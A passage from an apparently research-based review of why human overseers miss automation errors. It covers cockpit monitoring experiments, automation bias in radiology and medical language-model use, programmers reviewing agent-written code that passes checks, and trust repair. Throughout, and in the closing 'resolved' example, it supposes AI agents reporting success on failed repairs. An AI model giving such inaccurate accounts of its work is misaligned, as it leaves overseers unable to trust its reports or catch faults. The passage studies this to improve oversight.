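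For example, suppose a fault lights a lamp for ten seconds. Missing a fault does 1,000 units of harm, and each glance at the lamp does 1 unit by taking the operator away from other work. Glancing every ten seconds catches every fault and does 360 units of harm an hour. If there is one fault an hour, this is much better than ignoring the lamp, which does 1,000. If there is one fault every ten hours, ignoring the lamp does only 100 units an hour on average, so the best policy is never to look. Even glancing every 20 seconds would do 230 units an hour, 180 from the glances and 50 from the half of the faults it still misses. An operator who never looks is therefore complacent if faults come hourly but not if they come every ten hours, even though the operator misses every fault in both cases.

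*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for efficient monitoring. It assigned penalties to the ways people could divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, calculated which strategy had the lowest penalty, and compared this with data from an earlier experiment. Participants with steady, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties than necessary. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

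In that model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the lamp example it depends entirely on how often faults occur. So whether a participant counts as complacent may depend on the penalties the researcher wrote into the model, and the data can't show which penalties are right.

One reply to Moray and Inagaki is to measure directly how much people look at the display. Merritt and colleagues review eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures looked at the automated display less than people who caught them. Gouraud and colleagues add that operators look at the raw information less often when a system is automated than when they control it by hand. This rules out the possibility that the people who missed failures looked just as much and were unlucky, but it does not establish that they looked too little.

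In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) asked 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Participants could open the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, and the researchers counted how many of these they opened. People generally opened too few to confirm the diagnosis. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it were among those who had checked least, although some others who had checked little did not follow it.

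This measure does not depend on anyone missing a failure, so it avoids the objection that researchers define complacency by its result. But it uses complete verification as its standard, which may be more checking than the consequences of an error justify.

Moray and Inagaki, quoted in *Complacency* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, argue that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be poor system design. Aerossurance also describes a 2012 proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones to stop using the term and ask instead whether people recognised a risk and, if so, whether they decided to accept it. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better information may help an engineer who does not know that her backups could be empty, but not one who knows and has decided that a test restore takes too long.

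The dispute does not change the main experimental result, which is that people with other work to do noticed fewer failures when the automation was steady. A designer who wants those failures caught has a problem even if every operator behaved sensibly.

### Returning the task to manual control

People watched the engine gauges well when they did the task by hand, so researchers tried temporarily giving the task back to them. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used the same kind of flight simulation over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then gave them back to the automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. A third group kept the automation throughout.

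All the groups noticed few failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken over noticed significantly more than before, even though the automation was running again. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it shows that the benefit outlasted the manual period, but not whether it would have lasted until the next day or whether people would have needed another ten minutes of manual work every hour.

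The reason manual work helps is uncertain. It might remind people what a malfunction looks like, or it might re-establish the habit of looking at the gauges. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduced the benefit, along with the effects of steady reliability and task complexity, in a simulated network of simple connected units. That makes a common mechanism plausible, but the simulation fit results that were already known, which is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

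Bainbridge had recommended regular periods of hands-on control so that operators would keep their skills. The 1996 experiment supports the same practice for a different reason. Ten minutes of hands-on control improved monitoring, though that is too short a time to rebuild a lost skill.

### Showing people failures in training

Bahner and colleagues also tested whether people verify more if they have seen the system fail. During training with the diagnostic aid, some participants experienced a few of its failures, while the others only heard that failures were possible. Those who had experienced failures verified the aid's later recommendations more thoroughly.

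The training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis, which fits the 2010 review's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias. The experiment suggests that experience of failure can at least change how much people check, but a person can open the right reading and still fail to see that it contradicts the advice. With 24 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate reduction in such errors.

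The researchers did not follow participants over weeks or months of trouble-free use, so they could not observe how long the effect of the training lasts. The self-reinforcing pattern in the 2010 model suggests that it would fade, because every later success would be evidence against what the training taught.

### Inserting test faults

Airports face an extreme version of the problem, because very few bags contain a weapon. Their X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, a practice called *threat image projection*. Screeners mark anything suspicious, and a message then tells them whether the image contained a planted weapon. The planted weapons give screeners something to find and let their employer measure how often they find it.

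People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without automation. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Gouraud and colleagues cite a related result that people in a test of sustained attention detected signals more reliably when signals were more frequent.

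In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues looked for a way to reduce the errors people make when targets are rare. They found that rarity made people quicker to decide that nothing was there, rather than less able to tell a target from the clutter. Several attempts to change this failed, but a brief period with common targets and feedback after each picture helped. People then remained more willing to report a target through a later period with rare targets and no feedback. The experiments used a laboratory task and did not establish how often a working screener would need this refresher.

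The result supports planting faults even without the bonuses that Yin and colleagues proposed, since these volunteers changed their behaviour after practice and feedback. It also makes Bainbridge's warning about deliberate failures less worrying, because people who learn at once which faults were planted need not conclude that the system has become less reliable.

The detection rate for planted faults can still mislead an employer. If real errors occur in one task in a thousand and the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks, then about 98% of the errors a reviewer meets are planted. The reviewer will become good at finding whatever the planted errors have in common. A planted picture of a gun in a suitcase probably looks enough like a real gun for that skill to carry over. It is harder to know what to plant in an agent's work, because the errors that most need catching include some that nobody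 has thought of.

### From gauges to an agent's report

The engineer who reads "Fixed" is in much the same position as the participants who flew and monitored at the same time. She gave the repair to an agent so that she could do other work, and that work now competes for her attention. The cockpit experiments suggest that a reviewer who has time set aside only for checking would notice more than one who fits it around other tasks. They give little reason to expect that a reminder to stay alert would help as much.

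In the flight simulations, however, a participant who looked at the right gauge could see the malfunction. The engineer could read the agent's report carefully and still not learn that the file was empty. She would have to decide to open the file, which means searching for evidence rather than reacting to a signal. Bahner's experiment is a better guide here than the flight simulations because its participants also had to call up the information that would confirm or refute a diagnosis. But they knew which readings to open, and someone reviewing an unfamiliar repair often does not.

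The dispute about how often to check is easier to resolve in the engineer's case. A cockpit malfunction may need a response within seconds, but an empty backup file and its log stay on the server. Looking at the folder once at any time in the first three weeks would have revealed the defect while a good copy still existed. Since a check takes a minute and losing the customer database could close the company, the engineer clearly should have checked at least occasionally.

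The experiments were short, so they provide limited evidence about an engineer who works with an agent for a year. Attention declined within half an hour in people who were monitoring continuously, and that decline may have little in common with a habit of accepting reports that develops over hundreds of separate tasks. The automated routine also made no claims, so participants had to learn from experience how well it worked, whereas an agent can report success on its first task. Testing the effect of such a report requires other experiments, such as those in which programmers check code that an agent wrote. Records of use are better evidence of how people approve an agent's commands day after day.

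The cockpit research also hasn't tested its remedies on reports from AI agents. The 1996 experiment, for instance, measured only how people monitored the same gauges a few minutes after controlling them by hand.

The benefit of changing reliability may be the hardest to carry over to AI agents. An agent's reliability does change, from one kind of task to another and with each new version of the model. In the 1993 experiment, participants could see on the gauges when the routine was performing badly. But if an agent reports success even after failed repairs, its performance can worsen while its reports stay the same, so reading them is much closer to monitoring the steady routine.

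## Experiments on people who receive automated advice

The automated routine in the flight simulations handled malfunctions without giving advice, so those experiments measured only missed failures. Experiments on decision support can also measure how often people follow wrong advice.

### Comparing right, wrong and missing advice

In the usual experiment, people judge a set of cases for which the researchers know the correct answers. They judge some cases without advice, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. The cases without advice provide a baseline, which researchers need to distinguish people misled by wrong advice from people who would have got the case wrong anyway.

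Average accuracy across all cases is a poor measure of oversight, because it depends on how often the advice is wrong, and the researcher usually sets that rate. Someone who copied every recommendation would score perfectly whenever the advice was right. Only the cases with wrong advice show whether a person can catch the system's errors.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Half of the 80 students had the aid. The researchers told them that it could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction about six.

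| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 94% | 82% |
| Aid silent (6) | 59% | 97% |
| Aid wrong (6) | 35% | 100% |
| All (100) | 89% | 84% |

The students with the aid did better overall and much worse when it failed. They missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for the other students, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. (The figure of 100% follows from the report's totals. Students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.)

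The aid raised performance by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 on events it got wrong or missed. If people behaved the same way at any level of reliability, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five. This rough estimate treats all events as equally important, which they would not be in a real aircraft.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said it let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, so how they divided the work with the aid may have mattered more than how reliable they thought it was.

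Professional pilots also followed false warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked five other indicators of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

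In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no significant difference. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

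### Radiologists and pathologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones, though the last group had only five members.

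The experiment had no readings without advice, so it can't show how much of the difference came from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right alone, then correct suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40. If they would have got 40% right, the figures would be reversed. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the suggestions also came from a simulated system, so the experiment measured reactions to supposed AI advice. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, and a real product with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long.

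A later pilot study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, did include a baseline. Ten readers examined 60 mammogram cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cases in which the tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers the readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

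Readers did better with the tool on healthy breasts that it wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of these cases compared with 21% without it. They may have found it easier to reject a mark they could inspect than to search an area where the tool had marked nothing. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less intensively at the cancers the tool missed, making 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. This difference seems too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. All ten readers used the tool in the second round, so other changes between the rounds could also have contributed.

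False AI marks misled some readers of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The study had only nine readers, so a few individuals could account for the difference between the groups.

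The total harm can still be small if a system is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those, the pathologist adopted the AI's error and was less accurate as a result. That is 0.2% of all observations, which is the figure a hospital needs when deciding whether to buy the system. Anyone relying on pathologists to catch the AI's errors needs the rate among cases in which the AI was wrong, which was 10%.

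### Doctors who consult language models

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 doctors that compared those who had access to GPT-4, a language model, with those who had only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it.

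Other trials have found that access to a model does help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. None of these comparisons separates cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong, so they can't show how well doctors caught its errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. The second group had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores, so the course did not fully protect them. Because only about 70% of the doctors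 consulted the model, comparing whole groups probably understates the effect on a doctor who read the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician summarises the trial in *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tracked whether doctors changed their answers after seeing a language model's answer. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded their own answer, then saw one from CORA, a language model that searches and cites medical texts. They judged whether the cited texts supported CORA's answer, then gave their final answer.

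The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. They kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

The doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited texts supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, though, and a doctor who already doubted her own answer might have been more willing to think that a source supported CORA's. Every doctor also saw the advice, so some of the overall improvement could have come from thinking about the question a second time.

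### When a person with AI does worse than AI alone

CORA was right in 644 of the study's 736 decisions (87.5%), a higher rate than the doctors achieved with its help. Either the doctor's initial answer or CORA's was right in 692 decisions, so a doctor who always knew which answer to choose would have been right 94% of the time.

The doctors' final answers corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors, but they were wrong in 67 cases that CORA got right. If all errors are equally harmful, accepting all of CORA's answers would have done less harm. The doctors reduced total harm only if the errors they corrected were, on average, more than twice as harmful as the ones they introduced.

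In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. This loss was modest and varied considerably between experiments.

The loss was concentrated in tasks where the AI was more accurate than people. On those tasks, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Where people were more accurate, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, possibly because someone who is good at a task is also good at recognising when the AI has made a mistake. Combinations lost accuracy when the task was to choose between options, and did better when people and AI created something, such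 as a piece of text. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the evidence about them is weaker.

The experiments in the review date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most did not use language models as capable as current ones. If AI becomes more accurate than people at more tasks, the pattern in the review suggests that adding a person will reduce average accuracy more often. Human checks may still be useful. For example, a hospital may have a doctor check an AI's output to prevent a rare but disastrous error, which average accuracy counts the same as any other error. This only works if the doctor catches those errors in particular, which few of the experiments tested.

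### Following advice that fits existing beliefs

A person might accept wrong advice more readily when it matches what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called this *selective adherence*. In their study, people were more likely to follow a negative assessment when it was about someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but they did not follow algorithms more in general.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, looked for the same effect in hiring. They asked 260 German-speaking participants, most with no experience of personnel work, to review a simulated algorithm's scores for eight applicants to each of two jobs. Half saw fair scores, and the others saw scores about 10 points lower for Turkish applicants than for equally qualified Germans. Participants could change any score.

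People who saw the biased scores narrowed the gap between the German and Turkish applicants by about 4 points more, on average, than people who saw fair scores. This left more than half of the bias in place. Afterwards, 54 of the 130 people who had seen biased scores reported that the algorithm had favoured Germans, as did 15 of the 130 who had seen fair scores. People who had changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. Some people may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without recognising a pattern.

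The evidence for selective adherence was weak. People with warmer feelings towards Turkish people changed the algorithm's scores slightly more, but only for one of the two jobs (a correlation of 0.16). The measure included changes to every applicant's score in either direction, so it did not show whether people corrected the bias. People with more negative feelings were somewhat less likely to report a bias, but that analysis seems to have included all 260 participants, half of whom had no bias to notice.

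The experiment gives better evidence for a simpler kind of unevenness. People corrected part of an error but could not say what it was. An overseer who does that will not report the fault to anyone who could repair the algorithm. If the company then trained a new version on the edited scores, it could learn the remaining bias.

### Learning a bias from AI

Biased advice can also change how people judge cases on their own. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a series of experiments with about 1,400 participants. In one experiment, people looked briefly at 12 faces and decided whether they were more happy or more sad on average. An initial group chose "sad" about 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and chose "sad" about 65% of the time.

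New participants then did the task with this system. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Over time, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's also shifted towards "sad", from about half of trials to about 56%. The shift was greater than when people interacted with each other, partly because the AI had amplified the original bias and partly because participants treated its answers differently from a person's. They often underestimated how much the AI had influenced them. In another experiment, an accurate AI improved people's own judgements.

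This is a different problem from following a single wrong recommendation. If an overseer's own standard moves towards the system's, her unaided judgement is no longer an independent check on it. She will also agree with the system more often, which may look like evidence that it is accurate. The experiments used short sessions and ambiguous pictures, so it is uncertain how far a doctor's judgement of familiar cases would shift, or for how long.

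### Do explanations help?

If people follow wrong advice because they can't see how the system reached it, an explanation might expose the mistake. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes a test of this idea by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge how likely three possible causes were. The clinicians judged some cases without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary AI model and some with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased. For half the clinicians, the system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its prediction.

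The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered only about two of the lost points, although they should have made the fault visible. One biased model, for example, highlighted bone density, a sign of age, when it diagnosed pneumonia, a lung infection. Chance could explain the two-point difference, but the data are also consistent with a benefit of up to about seven points.

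Explanations can also make advice more persuasive without making it easier to evaluate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify product reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as the participants. The advice improved performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

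*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which highlighting areas of brain scans gave experts little extra benefit either. The 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw the highlighted areas. The second increase was not statistically significant.

The CORA results are more encouraging in one respect, because the doctors' judgements about citations helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When most of the doctors rating a question found a supporting citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other questions. A citation gives a doctor something to compare with the answer, whereas a highlighted area of an X-ray shows where a model found its evidence but not whether that evidence justifies the diagnosis. However, a doctor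 who has found one supporting passage may stop looking for reasons to disagree. Checking citations also takes time, and a system that gives five sources for every answer makes thorough checking less likely.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think about a case before they can adopt an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this with 199 participants, who had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. Some participants had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others had to press a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

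As a group, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than showing a suggestion and an explanation at once did, though people still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose a design by user satisfaction would tend to reject the more effective ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the designs may help least those who are most inclined to accept an answer without examining it.

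All the doctors in the CORA study recorded their own answer before seeing the system's, but they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Recording the first answer did let Chanda and colleagues identify those 17 cases. If the doctors had seen CORA's answer from the start, the researchers could not have told from a wrong final answer whether CORA had misled the doctor.

Advice may also change how sure a person is without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first impression. When they changed the rating, they gave that reason about as often as they said the AI had drawn their attention to something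 they had overlooked. A trainee who becomes more confident because they trust the AI has gained no new evidence from the image.

The order of opinions may matter less in some settings. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with an AI opinion than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. That result concerns overall performance, so doctors may still have accepted the AI's errors more often in one arrangement than in the other.

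The main drawback of deciding before seeing the advice is that the person has to do the work. A radiologist can form an opinion of a mammogram in under a minute, but an engineer who had to repair a backup script before reading an agent's solution would save no time by using the agent. She could instead check something smaller herself, such as whether the newest backup file is empty, before reading the agent's report that the script is fixed.

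## Experiments on checking after a success report or a reported fix

Someone who receives advice still has to make a decision, and may notice an error while thinking it through. An agent's report describes finished work, so its reader must first decide whether to examine that work at all. In the experiment closest to this situation, researchers gave programmers code that had already passed its tests and recorded what the programmers did before handing it over.

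### Code that passes its checks

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted AI output without examining it closely. Several said they had looked only at the visible result, such as whether a program ran. One said it "snapped me out of it" when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

People can't recall errors they never noticed, so the researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each did six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a single function. The researchers had decided in advance what the agent would deliver. In two tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect.

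The code had to pass a set of checks before participants could submit it. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass did not mean the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions.

In one task, the function had to calculate what each member of a club owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds, so anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. Another function had to merge overlapping bookings for a room, and the agent's version also merged bookings when one began exactly when the previous one ended. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed the booking error.

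Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

The 39% applies to these six defects, and it could have been close to zero if more of them had been like the one in the bookings task. No participants received the same code without a passing check, so the experiment can't show how much the pass discouraged people from looking further. It does show that most participants didn't find what the checks had missed, even with a warning about the checks' limits.

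### Checks that could not reveal the defect

Participants rarely accepted the code without doing anything. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got with each silent defect.

| Step | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
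| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps, for a total of 28. The largest drop-off came at the second step. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five others, they examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that showed the error but did not realise what it meant.

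Participants did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks but fixed the defect in 39%, so a manager who counted checks would get the wrong impression. Participants in Bahner's process-plant experiment knew which readings to open, but a programmer reviewing unfamiliar code has to work out what could be wrong before knowing what to test. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same, tried it, and found the defect.

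Time spent on a task was a better sign that someone had caught the defect than activity was. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the defects they found. They also left the keyboard idle for 62% of the time on the successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others, probably because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably indicate whether someone would catch a defect.

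### Confidence and performance

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left a silent defect unfixed. Average confidence was 4.08 on the bookings task, which all but one person got wrong, and 4.50 on the refunds task, which most people got right.

Participants worked on two rounds of three tasks and saw their first-round results before starting the second. They fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. One participant, after failing a task they had expected to pass, suspected a trap and decided to check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped. The share of tasks with some extra checking stayed the same, so people seem to have improved by choosing better tests and understanding the results.

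With the feedback, the share of defects that people fixed almost doubled, but their confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. Measuring only confidence would not have revealed the effect of the feedback.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right, though knowing that they had found something may have raised that rating. People's usual ratings did not predict who checked more. A reviewer's admission of having checked less than usual is therefore useful, but comparing two reviewers' ratings may reveal little.

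### After a visible failure

Interviewees had said that an obvious failure made them pay attention again. The experiment gave this idea mixed support. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a round's visible failure and 40% of those that came after it, so there was no overall effect.

Dissanayake and colleagues then divided the later tasks by how soon they followed the failure. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. If this difference is real, one task with correct code was enough to make people stop looking for defects.

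There are several reasons to doubt this result. The 11 tasks came from only six people, who may have been weaker programmers than the rest. The defects also differed in difficulty, and only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but this adjustment is rough with so few cases. In the test that treated people rather than tasks as the unit, chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one experiment in twenty (p = 0.046). The researchers also made this comparison alongside an overall one that had found nothing, and they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The counts also disagree slightly, since 12 and 1 make 13 of 35 tasks (37%), but the overall figure of 40% requires 14.

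The lack of an overall effect is weak evidence too. Each participant met the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds. Half of the tasks counted as "before" the failure were in the second round, after participants had already seen a visible failure in the first. In two of the three possible orders, exactly one correct task lay between that earlier failure and the next silent defect. Those cases could provide a second test of the contrast, although participants had also seen their first-round results by then.

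Participants could move on only when the checks passed, so a visible failure normally ended with a repair and a pass. The experiment therefore also can't separate the effect of seeing the agent fail from the effect of seeing the failure fixed. A study of reported fixes would have to vary what people learn about the repair while keeping the failure the same.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

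Researchers who study robots have varied what people hear after a failure. They call the attempt to win back confidence *trust repair*. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists its usual forms as apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and reports mixed evidence that they work. *When Robots Say No* (2025) also reports mixed results, and notes that repair strategies have failed to restore trust to its level before the failure.

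According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), when a robot fails, an apology that accepts the blame can restore more trust than a denial, and a denial is sometimes worse than no response. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation attributed the failure to something outside the robot. These findings come from different comparisons, so they need not conflict. In both cases, trust depended on whom or what the message blamed, but that is a poor guide to whether the fault will return.

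*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that a robot's apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as its failures accumulate. Trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails again after a simpler attempt to repair trust. People seem to learn from the later failures they can see.

The effect on checking is less clear, because most of these experiments ask people how much they trust the robot. For example, *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) describes a planned online task in which people sort boxes with a robot that makes an error and then gives either an ordinary or a humorous apology. Participants would rate their trust, their willingness to use the robot again and several other reactions on seven-point scales. The plan includes no measure of whether they look more closely at the next box.

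*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked participants' trust in a robot through a success, a failure, an apology and a short period of reflection. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct its behaviour than about its apology, while optimistic ones tended to accept a single error and did not ask for new evidence. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust the apology had restored, whereas those aged 25 to 30 kept it longer. These differences suggest that the same message could satisfy one overseer and leave another wanting proof. An overseer who wants proof may still not look for it, especially if that takes time away from other work.

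*When Robots Say No* also cites an experiment that recorded what people did. In a simulated emergency, fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair trust after its failure than if it had tried during the failure. This is better evidence than a rating because following a robot is a real choice. However, whether people followed the robot does not measure checking, because a person can follow it while looking for exit signs or refuse to follow it without examining anything.

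In the programming experiment, participants became much better at finding defects while their confidence stayed almost the same, which is a reason not to use trust ratings as a substitute for measuring how people check work. The reverse could happen after an apology, where people might report much more trust but inspect the work as often as before. None of these trust-repair experiments shows which pattern is more common.

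### "Resolved" as an all-clear

Joachim Meyer's research on how people use warning systems offers a more useful way to think about a reported fix. He distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which in his narrow sense is not acting when there is no alarm. An engineer complies when she opens the backup folder after an alert, and relies on the system when she leaves the folder closed because no alert has arrived.

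The distinction matters because each response depends on a different property of the alarm. Suppose one backup in ten fails, and a monitoring program raises an alarm for 90% of the failed backups and 5% of the good ones. Over 1,000 nights it raises 135 alarms, 90 of them real. It stays silent on the other 865 nights, but 10 of those backups have failed, so the chance of a failed backup on a silent night is 1.2%. If the program instead misses half of the failures, the share of alarms that are real falls from 67% to 53%, and the chance of a failed backup on a silent night rises to 5.5%. An engineer who judged the program by its alarms would notice some decline but could easily miss the more important change, which is the higher risk on silent nights.

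She also finds out about false alarms whenever she responds to them, but she learns about missed failures only if she opens the folder on some quiet nights.

In the flight and mammogram experiments, people who missed problems that a computer aid had not flagged were relying on the aid in this sense, because they had to infer from the lack of a flag that nothing was wrong.

"Resolved" is an explicit all-clear about something that has just failed, whereas a quiet night follows no particular sign of trouble. Suppose an agent repairs 70% of faults correctly, and reports "resolved" after 95% of its successful repairs and 80% of its failed ones. Out of 1,000 repairs, it makes 905 such reports, and 240 of them are wrong. The risk after "resolved" is 27%, more than three times the 8.2% for routine work in the earlier example. The figures are invented, but repairs are often harder than routine tasks.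 When they are, a sensible overseer would check more after a reported fix than after an ordinary report of success, rather than closing the ticket and checking less.

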